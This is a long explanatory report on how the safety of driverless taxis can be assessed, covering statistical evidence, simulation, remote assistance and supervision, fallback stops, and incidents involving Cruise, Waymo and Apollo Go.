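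Driving without failures in one setting can be weak evidence of safety in another, even when the change should make driving easier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked through an invented case in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Although the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

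The assessor couldn't honestly make the starting assumption for a move in the other direction, from Phoenix to a city with heavy snow, because they should expect the new conditions to be worse. The same applies to freeways, since Waymo's miles on surface streets are little help in predicting what happens when a car enters a construction zone at 65 mph.

### Events that nobody has seen

So far, the question has been how often a familiar kind of harm happens. Unforeseen events add another difficulty because nobody has identified their causes. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developers test it for a billion miles.

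In the first world, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Over a billion miles of testing, the developers encounter each kind about ten times and can, with luck, fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, and the same testing reveals only about 1% of them. Even if the developers fix every one of those perfectly, the rate of surprises barely falls, from one per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

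In the second pattern, which statisticians call a heavy tail, very many kinds of event, each extremely rare, together make up much of the total. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that such a pattern could defeat any developer who relies on finding failures by driving and then fixing them. Counting surprises per mile cannot distinguish the two patterns, at least until the count shows whether repairs are lowering the rate.

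During their wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised a way to estimate how often something entirely new will turn up, and Good published it in 1953. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the standard form, in which the Good-Turing estimator divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the size of the sample.

Suppose a company logs every situation its cars handled wrongly and sorts them into kinds. After 100 million miles, 50 kinds have occurred exactly once. Dividing 50 by 100 million gives one new kind every 2 million miles. If its fleet drives 4 million miles a week, the company should therefore expect about two new kinds a week, even if it has fixed every problem it has seen.

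If a kind of event occurs at a rate of r per mile, the probability of not seeing it in n miles is about e^(−rn), and the probability of seeing it exactly once is about rn × e^(−rn). Adding the second probability over all kinds shows that the expected number of kinds seen exactly once is about n times the expected combined rate of the kinds still unseen. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by n estimates that combined rate, even if nobody knows what the unseen events are or how many kinds exist.

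In Koopman's first world, the developers would probably find no kind of event that had occurred only once, and could conclude that few surprises remained. In the second, they would find about 990 such kinds in a billion miles, which implies a new kind every 1.01 million miles, so they would know that their repairs were hardly helping.

Yet researchers have seldom connected the idea to the risks of deploying machine-learning systems, according to *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026). The paper extends it to count situations that a system has met too few times, as well as those it has never met. Waymo's release review includes a related check of how often its staff discover new high-severity scenarios, but the company doesn't publish the rate.

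The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of event. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. The scene adds one to the count if staff give it its own heading, but nothing if they file it under "pedestrian". A company that wanted a low figure could use broad headings, so an outsider would need to see the log as well as the total. The estimate also holds only if the cars detect their own mistakes and future miles resemble past ones, so fifty rare kinds recorded in Phoenix can't be used to predict how many more will appear in Boston in January.

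A more basic limit is that the estimate treats all kinds of event alike. The 50 kinds in the example may all have been harmless, such as stopping for a floating balloon, and the next may kill someone. The company could count only the kinds that caused serious injury. If two of the 50 did, the estimate would be one new harmful kind per 50 million miles, but a count of two could easily have been zero or five. If none did, the estimate would be zero, which nobody should believe. The company would then have to fall back on the 3/n rule, which after 100 million miles gives an upper limit of three deaths per 100 million miles from new kinds of event, nearly three times the death rate for human drivers from all causes.

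Neither calculation sets an upper bound on how many people one event could hurt. Both also assume that events happen independently, and a faulty update that reached every car on the same night would break that assumption.

### Simulation and other cheaper evidence

Gathering evidence by driving is slow and exposes people to risk, so developers look for other evidence. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the usual calculation. For each scenario, engineers multiply how often it occurs, how likely the car is to crash in it, and how bad the crash would be. They add up the results across the operational design domain.

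Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van once per 100,000 miles, the simulated taxi hits the child in one run out of 1,000, and one in five of those collisions causes a serious injury. This scenario contributes 0.002 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a tenth of the invented fleet's total. On real roads, the company would have to drive an average of 100 million miles to see one such collision. In a simulator, engineers can run the scene many thousands of times without hurting anyone.

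A risk estimate from simulation can still be wrong in three ways. If children step into the road three times as often as assumed, the risk from that scenario is three times as high as estimated. If the simulated child moves more predictably than real ones, the estimated crash rate will be too low. And a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, so the estimate leaves out unforeseen events altogether. Simulated miles therefore can't simply replace real ones, even though Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, which is 36 times the RAND figure.

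Developers can at least make the list of foreseen events longer. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use a language model to generate difficult situations for autonomous systems. A second model critiques each one, a simulator runs it, and the first model then either varies the scenarios that caused trouble or generates different ones. In their simulations, this method found more hazards than the older scenario-generation techniques they compared it with. It is a good way to find faults before the public encounters them, but it can't establish how often the scenarios happen on the road, because inventing a scenario gives no information about its frequency.

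Another option is to count something more common than crashes. In an example from ISO 21448, which Betschinske and colleagues analyse, engineers validate an emergency braking system by counting the times it brakes for no reason. Most of those events hurt nobody, so they are frequent enough to measure, and requiring them to be rarer than human rear-end collisions is a cautious test. For other failures, the link between the events counted and crashes is less clear. A fleet might halve its hard braking by ignoring more shadows, but the same change could make it ignore a person in dark clothes.

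Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that checks the car's planned movements and either allows or blocks them. In their example, it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two failures to intervene. Failing to intervene is usually far more dangerous, but a crude log may record only "four failures". They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log leaves some doubt, because when the monitor stops the car, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and engineers have to reconstruct it by simulation.

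Waymo combines several of these sources. According to Favarò and colleagues, its predicted collision rate draws on real collisions, near misses, and simulations of how those events could have gone, and the company later compares its predictions with what happens in service. They also say, sensibly, that no single method covers every risk. The later comparison is the most valuable part because it can show that a simulator underestimates the risk, though it works best for collisions that happen often enough to count.

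Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the published proposals for reducing the amount of driving needed for validation. They found that every proposal had gaps or other serious shortcomings and none could fully replace tests on real roads. Their review also covers driver-assistance systems, which require much shorter test distances than driverless taxis.

### Promising less at a time

A company that can't prove its cars safe for the next billion miles may still be able to justify driving the next few million. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a small fleet, so few people are exposed while the uncertainty is greatest, and makes a safety claim only about a limited period ahead. If that period passes safely, the extra evidence supports a larger claim and a larger fleet.

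Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven some distance without an event can drive roughly another nineteenth of that distance with a 95% chance of no event. After 275 million miles with no deaths, that is about 14 million miles, which Waymo's present fleet would take more than three weeks to drive. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 taxis would drive that far in about a day, so it would need far more evidence before anyone could claim a 95% chance of even one month without a death.

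## What did the human driver do for safety, and who does it now?

A company that can't prove how its taxis will handle the next unforeseen event could put a person in the driver's seat to catch mistakes. Whether that would help depends on what drivers do for safety, which includes more than steering. A taxi driver smells smoke, notices a coat caught in the door, helps an unsteady passenger onto the pavement, talks to the police after a crash, and refuses to take out a car with a damaged wheel. Without a driver, software, remote staff or the passengers have to do these jobs, and some may not get done.

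### The driver's other duties

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen list four kinds of safety work that engineers used to leave to the driver. Drivers handle situations nobody planned for. They notice when conditions are beyond what the car can handle, for example when a downpour follows a sunny forecast. They adjust to what others are doing on the street. For example, a driver who sees a building on fire a few blocks ahead will turn off early, while a robotaxi may drive on and get in the way of the fire engines. Drivers are also expected to obey the law even when breaking it looks harmless, for example by rolling through a stop sign at an empty junction.

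In a driverless taxi, the software has to do all this, and detecting its own limits may be the hardest part. If its training data contained too few people in yellow clothes, it might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and then nothing would prompt it to stop or request help.

British researchers have studied what happens inside the car. For the Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services* (2025), 91 people, ten of them children, put on virtual-reality headsets and rode in a simulated self-driving taxi. Each went through three of six emergencies:

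- a stranger tries to open the door at a red light
- a fellow passenger falls ill
- the taxi misses its stop
- floodwater blocks the road
- the taxi catches fire and the doors won't open
- another vehicle hits the taxi from behind

The participants then described what they would have to do. In an ordinary taxi, the driver recognises the emergency, decides whether everyone should get out, calls for help and arranges the rest of the journey. In a driverless taxi, the passenger has to do much of this. During the fire, the passenger has to find a way to open the doors, and a wheelchair user may also need a ramp, with no driver there to put it down. The researchers concluded that disabled, older and very young passengers would have the most difficulty. Participants wanted manual door releases, emergency stop buttons and a live person to talk to.

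The scenes lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, and the study doesn't show how often such emergencies happen or how many people they would injure. But it does point to a kind of injury missing from Waymo's figures, which count crashes and so would not include a passenger who breathed in smoke in a car that hadn't hit anything.

| The driver's job | Who or what does it in a driverless taxi |
|---|---|
| Steering, braking and watching the road | The automated driving system |
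| Stopping when conditions become too difficult | The automated driving system, if it recognises the problem |
| Noticing smoke or a trapped coat | Sensors, if the maker has fitted suitable ones; otherwise the passenger or a passer-by |
| Helping people out of the car | Other passengers, passers-by or the emergency services |
| Calling an ambulance and talking to police | Remote staff or the passenger |
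| Refusing to drive a damaged car | Depot staff before a trip; software and remote staff during it |
| Closing a door that a passenger left open | A worker who travels to the car |

Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* mentions gig workers who do the last job, and describes another that is much more dangerous. After a crash, someone may have to work out whether a person is trapped under the car, which may have no sensors there and may have lost others in the impact. Cruise's software failed at this in 2023, and the car moved off with a pedestrian underneath, whereas a human driver would probably have got out to look.

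In the crash near the school in Santa Monica, a remote worker did some of this work after the impact, but nobody outside the car had any part in the braking. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting the child, who fell and then walked to the curb. An agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

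### Supervision, remote assistance, remote driving and fleet monitoring

Companies describe their remote staff in confusing ways. In early 2026, seven of them wrote about these workers to US Senator Edward Markey, who published the letters together. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff of Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, to dispatchers who advise human drivers. In the same collection, Zoox writes that its team "monitors the robotaxis" but is not "in the loop" until a car requests help, and Nuro refers to remote assistants who "supervise vehicles".

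Koopman separates the roles by who is supposed to notice the problem. A supervisor has to notice it and intervene even if the car does not signal for help. If the car has to detect the problem and send a question, the person who answers is making a decision for the car but isn't supervising it.

| Role | What the person does | Who has to notice the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Watches a vehicle drive, ready to intervene in time | The person |
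| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | Usually the car |
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes or accelerates from elsewhere | The person, while driving |
| Fleet monitoring | Watches connections, alerts and workloads across many vehicles | The person, but only if the problem shows up in the data |

Supervision can also be remote, if someone watches a single car through its cameras with a stop button at hand. Fleet monitoring is much less detailed. Zoox, for example, tracks its remote staff's workload and puts fewer cars into service when it gets too high. That can prevent a backlog of requests, but it won't reveal that one car is about to pull out in front of a cyclist.

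### One request for remote assistance

Suppose a Waymo comes up behind a removal van that blocks its lane, and the software can't determine whether the van is parked. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system assigns it to an available human agent certified for that type of question. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car stays in control while it waits, and it resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before anyone answers.

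If the question is still open, the agent looks at the scene and answers it or suggests a path around the van. The software checks the suggestion against what the sensors currently detect and can reject it. In an example from the letter, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so. After a request, the agent returns to a pool and takes the next one, probably from a different car. On average, an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds".

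Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. Half of the agents worked in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between a car and a centre was 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

If each question took 30 seconds, seventy people could answer 8,400 an hour, or nearly three per vehicle. They could fall behind if hundreds of cars needed answers at once, for example during a power cut. To supervise 3,000 cars around the clock, with one person watching each car, Waymo would need about 12,600 people working 40 hours a week.

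The fleet has grown since February. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, puts it at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With the same 70 agents, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles per agent, but the number of agents may well have changed too.

### Why remote staff can't stop a two-second crash

If a child steps into the road 27 metres ahead of a taxi travelling at 30 mph, the taxi will reach the child in two seconds. Even if an agent in Michigan were already watching this car and had a brake button, they could not stop it in time. The picture would take 0.15 seconds to arrive, the agent would need perhaps 1.5 seconds to understand it and press the button, and the command would take another 0.15 seconds to return. By then the taxi would have travelled 24 metres, leaving less than 3 metres to stop, and hard braking from 30 mph takes about 11 metres.

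If the agent were in the Philippines, the command would arrive just as the taxi reached the child. Even with no connection delay, the taxi would still hit the child at about 19 mph. But if the taxi's own software detected the child at once and reached full braking within half a second, the taxi would stop about 9 metres short.

Waymo leaves the car to avoid collisions in real time. Waymo told Markey in a letter that requests for help "aren't designed" for this, and its agents don't watch a car and wait for it to make a mistake.

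This arrangement works well when the software detects its own uncertainty and the car can wait for an answer. It gives no protection when the software makes an error with high confidence. For example, if the software mistakes the reflection on a polished tanker for open road, it won't send a question, so no agent will check the scene.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to each of seven companies on February 3, 2026. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, compares the replies and draws partly on later correspondence. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars receive remote help.

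| Company | Remote driving? | One-way delay | Location of remote staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Nevada |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
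| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst | United States |

Waymo argued that the number of requests is not a useful measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests without an answer. That is a fair objection to publishing only the raw number, but Waymo could also publish how often an agent's answer changed what a car did, which would show how much the service depends on people. Waymo called this information a trade secret. It also treated the number of vehicles per operator as confidential, although its letter gives the size of the fleet and the number of staff on duty.

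Markey also asked about any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional answered directly, and it reported none. Waymo and May Mobility claimed confidentiality, Tesla skipped the question, and Zoox referred to its federal crash reports.

Tesla, unlike the others, lets its staff drive a car remotely, but only when the car is stationary or barely moving. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February it had used the tool only in training.

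Delay matters much more for remote driving than for advice. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time, which could be enough to hit someone standing at the bumper. Tesla's low speed limit reduces the danger, but nobody outside the company can judge how much remains without knowing the delay.

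The office also criticised Waymo because its staff in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. Knowledge of local rules matters when an agent interprets an American road sign. Waymo says it teaches these staff the local US rules, and an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined its training in 2025. But neither the licence nor the training shows how often agents give the right answer, and the letters contain no error rates.

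### A wrong answer about a school bus

On January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car hit nobody. These findings are preliminary, and the published account doesn't explain the agent's mistake.

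The senator's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of an American licence might have contributed. Neither seems a likely explanation, since the agent was in Michigan and the car had already stopped. More worryingly, the car's ability to reject bad advice did not help. The software can reject a suggested path if the car's sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but when it requests help because it can't interpret a scene, it is much less able to reject the answer.

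The human answer made the outcome worse here, because the car had been right to stop. But five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved, so a person behind the wheel might not have done better. There also isn't enough evidence to blame wrong answers for every such case. Waymo's cars had a wider problem with school buses, and in November federal regulators began reviewing whether the company's recall had fixed it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

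Waymo didn't mention the incident in its letter to Markey, sent five weeks later. The incident also weakens the industry's claim that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety. Koopman argues that assistants affect safety whenever their answers change what the car does, and that there would be no point in asking them if their answers never did. He is right, although this doesn't make the assistant a driver. The assistant is responsible for answering one question carefully, and the company for asking it clearly and giving the assistant a good enough view.

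### Would a supervisor reduce the remaining risk?

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Supervising a car that almost never makes a mistake is a similar task, and the supervisor has less to keep them alert as the car's driving improves.

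The best-known failure happened in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car with a paid operator behind the wheel killed a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, recount that the operator was looking at a phone throughout the trip. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators' behavior, but rarely did. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor.

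Raji and Dobbe also discuss a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, ran into a truck. Neither the car nor its driver braked. The NTSB named the driver's overreliance on automation as one of the causes. The driver was a car owner, not a trained operator, so the crash is weaker evidence of what a professional supervisor could do.

Neither crash proves that supervisors are useless, because crash reports don't include the crashes that supervisors prevent. Better evidence comes from Waymo's 2020 account of 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all of them driven with a trained operator behind the wheel. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found another 29. If the simulations were right, the operators prevented about 60% of the contacts, although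 Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

So trained supervisors can prevent many crashes, at least with the software of 2019. But they prevented only about one contact per 210,000 miles. At 25 mph, that is more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Waymo's current fleet has an injury crash about every 1.5 million miles, which at the same speed would be once in 30 working years.

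A supervisor could prevent only some of those crashes. They could do little, for example, about a speeding car that hits the taxi from behind at a red light. Teoh and colleagues judged the taxi to be the main contributor in at most ten of 64 Waymo crashes. If supervisors prevented all ten, caused no crashes themselves and didn't affect the rest, the total would fall by about 16%.

At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars have about 2.7 injury crashes, of which supervisors would prevent 0.4. Supervising the cars would take 160,000 hours a week, which at an assumed $25 an hour would cost roughly $4 million, or nearly $10 million for each injury crash prevented. Most of these crashes would involve only minor injuries, and HSE valued preventing even a death at only £1.65 million in its guide to ALARP. A company applying that rule could therefore reasonably refuse to pay this much.

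The estimate could understate how much supervisors improve safety. An alert driver can avoid some crashes that other road users would have caused, and a supervisor might stop a new kind of failure that would have killed several people, a benefit that the average crash rate doesn't measure.

The estimate also applies only to a fleet with a long record on familiar roads. A supervisor is much more useful when a company enters a new city, starts driving on freeways or changes its software substantially. People are also better at catching mistakes that develop slowly. A car heading into a construction closure may pass warning signs and cones for several seconds, which gives an alert supervisor time to brake. The fourth premise, that a supervisor would add little, is therefore plausible for injuries on the surface streets where Waymo has driven for years. There is no comparable public evidence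 for Tesla's service.

### What "without human oversight" describes

The phrase "without human supervision" is accurate for the driving. While a Waymo carries a passenger, no person has the job of watching it and correcting its mistakes. But the phrase is misleading as a description of the whole service, because people respond to the cars' requests for guidance, deal with crashes, repair the cars and decide where they may operate. Some laws require a company to have such people available.

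"Without supervision" means that a person may help when the car detects a problem or a passenger calls, but nobody is responsible for noticing a dangerous mistake that the car has missed.

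## Is a vehicle that stops when it is unsure safe?

When a driverless taxi detects a problem, it usually stops. On a quiet street that is often the safest thing it can do. But a stopped taxi can block an ambulance, another car can run into it, and hundreds of taxis with the same software can stop at once.

### From a problem to a standstill

Engineers call this response the fallback. Suppose heavy rain blinds some of a taxi's sensors. The driving system detects the poor data, or detects that rain this heavy is outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to handle. It estimates how well the car can still drive, chooses a suitable manoeuvre, and brings the car to a stable stop, called the minimal risk condition. Remote staff then help it continue, or a crew collects it.

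The "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is misleading. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the SAE definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk may be well above the lowest the car could have achieved.

Cruise based how a car responded to a fault on how much driving ability the car had left, according to investigation reports that Cruise (2024) filed with California's regulator. With a tolerable fault, the car finished its trip and returned to base. With a worse one, it pulled over, and if the main driving system failed completely, it braked quickly in its lane. A car that can't see shouldn't search for a place to pull over, but the best response also depends on what is around the car.

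| Manoeuvre | What the car must still be able to do | When it is the worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brake | On a fast road, a level crossing or tram tracks, or in front of a fire engine |
| Pull over | See and steer for a short distance | When somebody is under the car or close beside it |
| Drive on to a safe place | Drive almost normally, perhaps for several minutes | When the brakes or the main sensors are failing |

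Stopping in the lane is the simplest response for the car, but it can obstruct other traffic. In September 2022 a robotaxi stopped on San Francisco's streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes, until an employee moved it. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, use this case to argue that simply stopping is not always the safest response to a failure. Stopping on a freeway is more directly dangerous. If an identical car hits a stopped taxi at 60 mph, the taxi's change in velocity (delta-v) is about 30 mph, which gives each occupant roughly a one in nine risk of serious injury.

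Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to move again using sensors or software that may already have made a mistake. Driving on is best for a car that has lost one of its many cameras and is halfway through a tunnel. But a car with weak brakes risks hitting someone at every further junction.

### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

In Cruise's best-known crash, a taxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her because it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. At about 9:29 p.m., the taxi, which was empty, and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. The light turned green, and the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

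| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The pedestrian crosses the taxi's lane against a "Do Not Walk" signal, while the taxi speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic in her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.8 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
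| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.8 | The taxi stops, and starts moving again about a twentieth of a second later |
| 1.8 to 8.8 | The taxi drags her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before it stops for good |

The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the system had misinterpreted the scene, and it found no broken part and no software fault in the narrow sense.

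The software's most serious error was to classify the impact as a side collision. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision with a person, but for a side collision it ordered the car to pull over to the edge of the road. The software decided which side had been hit from the positions it had tracked just before the impact. By then the front of the car hid most of the pedestrian from the laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane.

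The second error was in the map, which had the edge of the outermost lane in the wrong place. The taxi was already in that lane and had no better place to stop. With a correct map, it would probably have stayed where it was despite the first error.

A human driver would probably have hit her too. When she landed, the taxi was doing about 18 mph, and hard braking from that speed takes about 4.3 metres. To stop in time, a driver would have had roughly a quarter of a second to react and get the brakes working, but Exponent puts a typical driver's response at up to 1.5 seconds. With so little time, experts disagree about whether even the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, while Koopman reads Exponent's figures as showing that immediate braking would have prevented it. He also criticises the taxi for accelerating while she was in its lane,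 and for failing to treat a collision a few feet away as a warning.

There is no such disagreement about what happened next. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known there had been an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating". The taxi's left-side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet.

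Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move again. He is right in a case like this, because waiting ten seconds for somebody to look does little harm when a car has just hit something and stopped on a city street.

### What followed for Cruise

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. They met regulators that day and played, or tried to play, a video of the whole event. A poor internet connection probably disrupted the video in three meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud.

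On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, called this a "self-inflicted wound". It found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, although it interviewed only Cruise's side.

The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also paid the pedestrian more than $8 million, according to a news report cited in Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). Cruise's silence caused much of the damage to the company, but a manoeuvre that engineers had added for safety caused the pedestrian's further injuries.

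### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also requested confirmation from remote staff that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

This worked for the first few hours. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. and answers slowed. Cars waiting at dark junctions added to traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

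Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news reports wrongly described these stops as 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. A crew or tow truck had to collect the car in 62 cases, according to a company spokesperson cited in KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

The count of long stops includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so it overstates how many happened at dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would not have involved one.

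The weak point was the shared pool of remote staff. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for its whole fleet. If 829 cars sent a question at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait about six minutes. It might then have to send another question at the next junction. The remote staff were also answering cars in other cities that evening, and Waymo has not published how long the answers took.

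A large power cut is easy to foresee, though Waymo called this one a "novel challenge". Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes a robotics expert at George Mason University as saying that "California loses power all the time". Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals, but not for so many cars requesting confirmation at once. It conceded that the confirmation rule dated from its early days and needed to match its present scale. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure in the cars. But the rule that made the cars wait was part of their software, so the two kinds of failure are not entirely separate.

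Waymo has since made several changes:

- An alert now tells staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask fewer questions.
- The company says it can bring in more staff during a major incident, but at a city hearing in March 2026 its representatives could not say how many it had added.

Fewer questions to agents should mean fewer stalled cars, but some cars will enter a dark junction without consulting an agent who might have told them to wait. That seems a reasonable trade if most of the questions were unnecessary, as Waymo's account implies, but the company has not published how often agents answered "no". Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Such drills would at least test the changes before the next large power cut.

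### A hundred stopped taxis in Wuhan

Apollo Go taxis began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, 2026). Caixin Global puts the company's fleet in the city at more than 1,000, so perhaps a tenth of the taxis failed together.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours because the car stopped on an elevated ring road. Customer service didn't answer. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The Republic reports that other passengers were also afraid to get out, because their cars had stopped in a middle lane with vehicles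 passing on both sides.

Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the taxis. This was partly luck, since such collisions can easily hurt someone at ring-road speeds.

The police said only that they suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with the company's servers, and said they should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. If Zhu is right about the cause, the cars may still have been able to detect their surroundings and steer, and stopping in a live lane was a poor fallback.

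### Why many taxis can fail together

Engineers call it common-cause failure when one event disables several things that were expected to fail separately. In San Francisco, the cause was a power cut combined with a limited number of remote staff. In Wuhan, it was probably a network or server fault. A faulty software update or an error in a shared map could also cause this kind of failure.

Human errors are mostly independent. If one driver misreads a junction, a driver across town is no more likely to misread another. Fog, ice and New Year's Eve are exceptions, and human drivers were stuck in the same jams during the San Francisco power cut. But each of them could decide when to cross without waiting for an answer from the same 70 people.

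An average can hide this difference. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 taxis, and each taxi breaks down in its lane once a year. The first company's breakdowns are spread over the year, while the second's all happen in the same hour. Each company has ten recovery crews, and a crew needs half an hour to clear a car.

| | Spread over the year | All in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
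| Typical wait until a crew has cleared the car | Half an hour | About 25 hours |
| Time until the last car is gone | Half an hour | 50 hours |
| Total time that cars block a lane | 500 hours | About 25,000 hours |

Both fleets have the same number of breakdowns, but the second blocks the roads for 50 times as long because its cars have to queue for the crews. Real recoveries would be faster, since most of the cars in San Francisco needed only an answer from an agent. But the cars share agents too, and queue for them in the same way.

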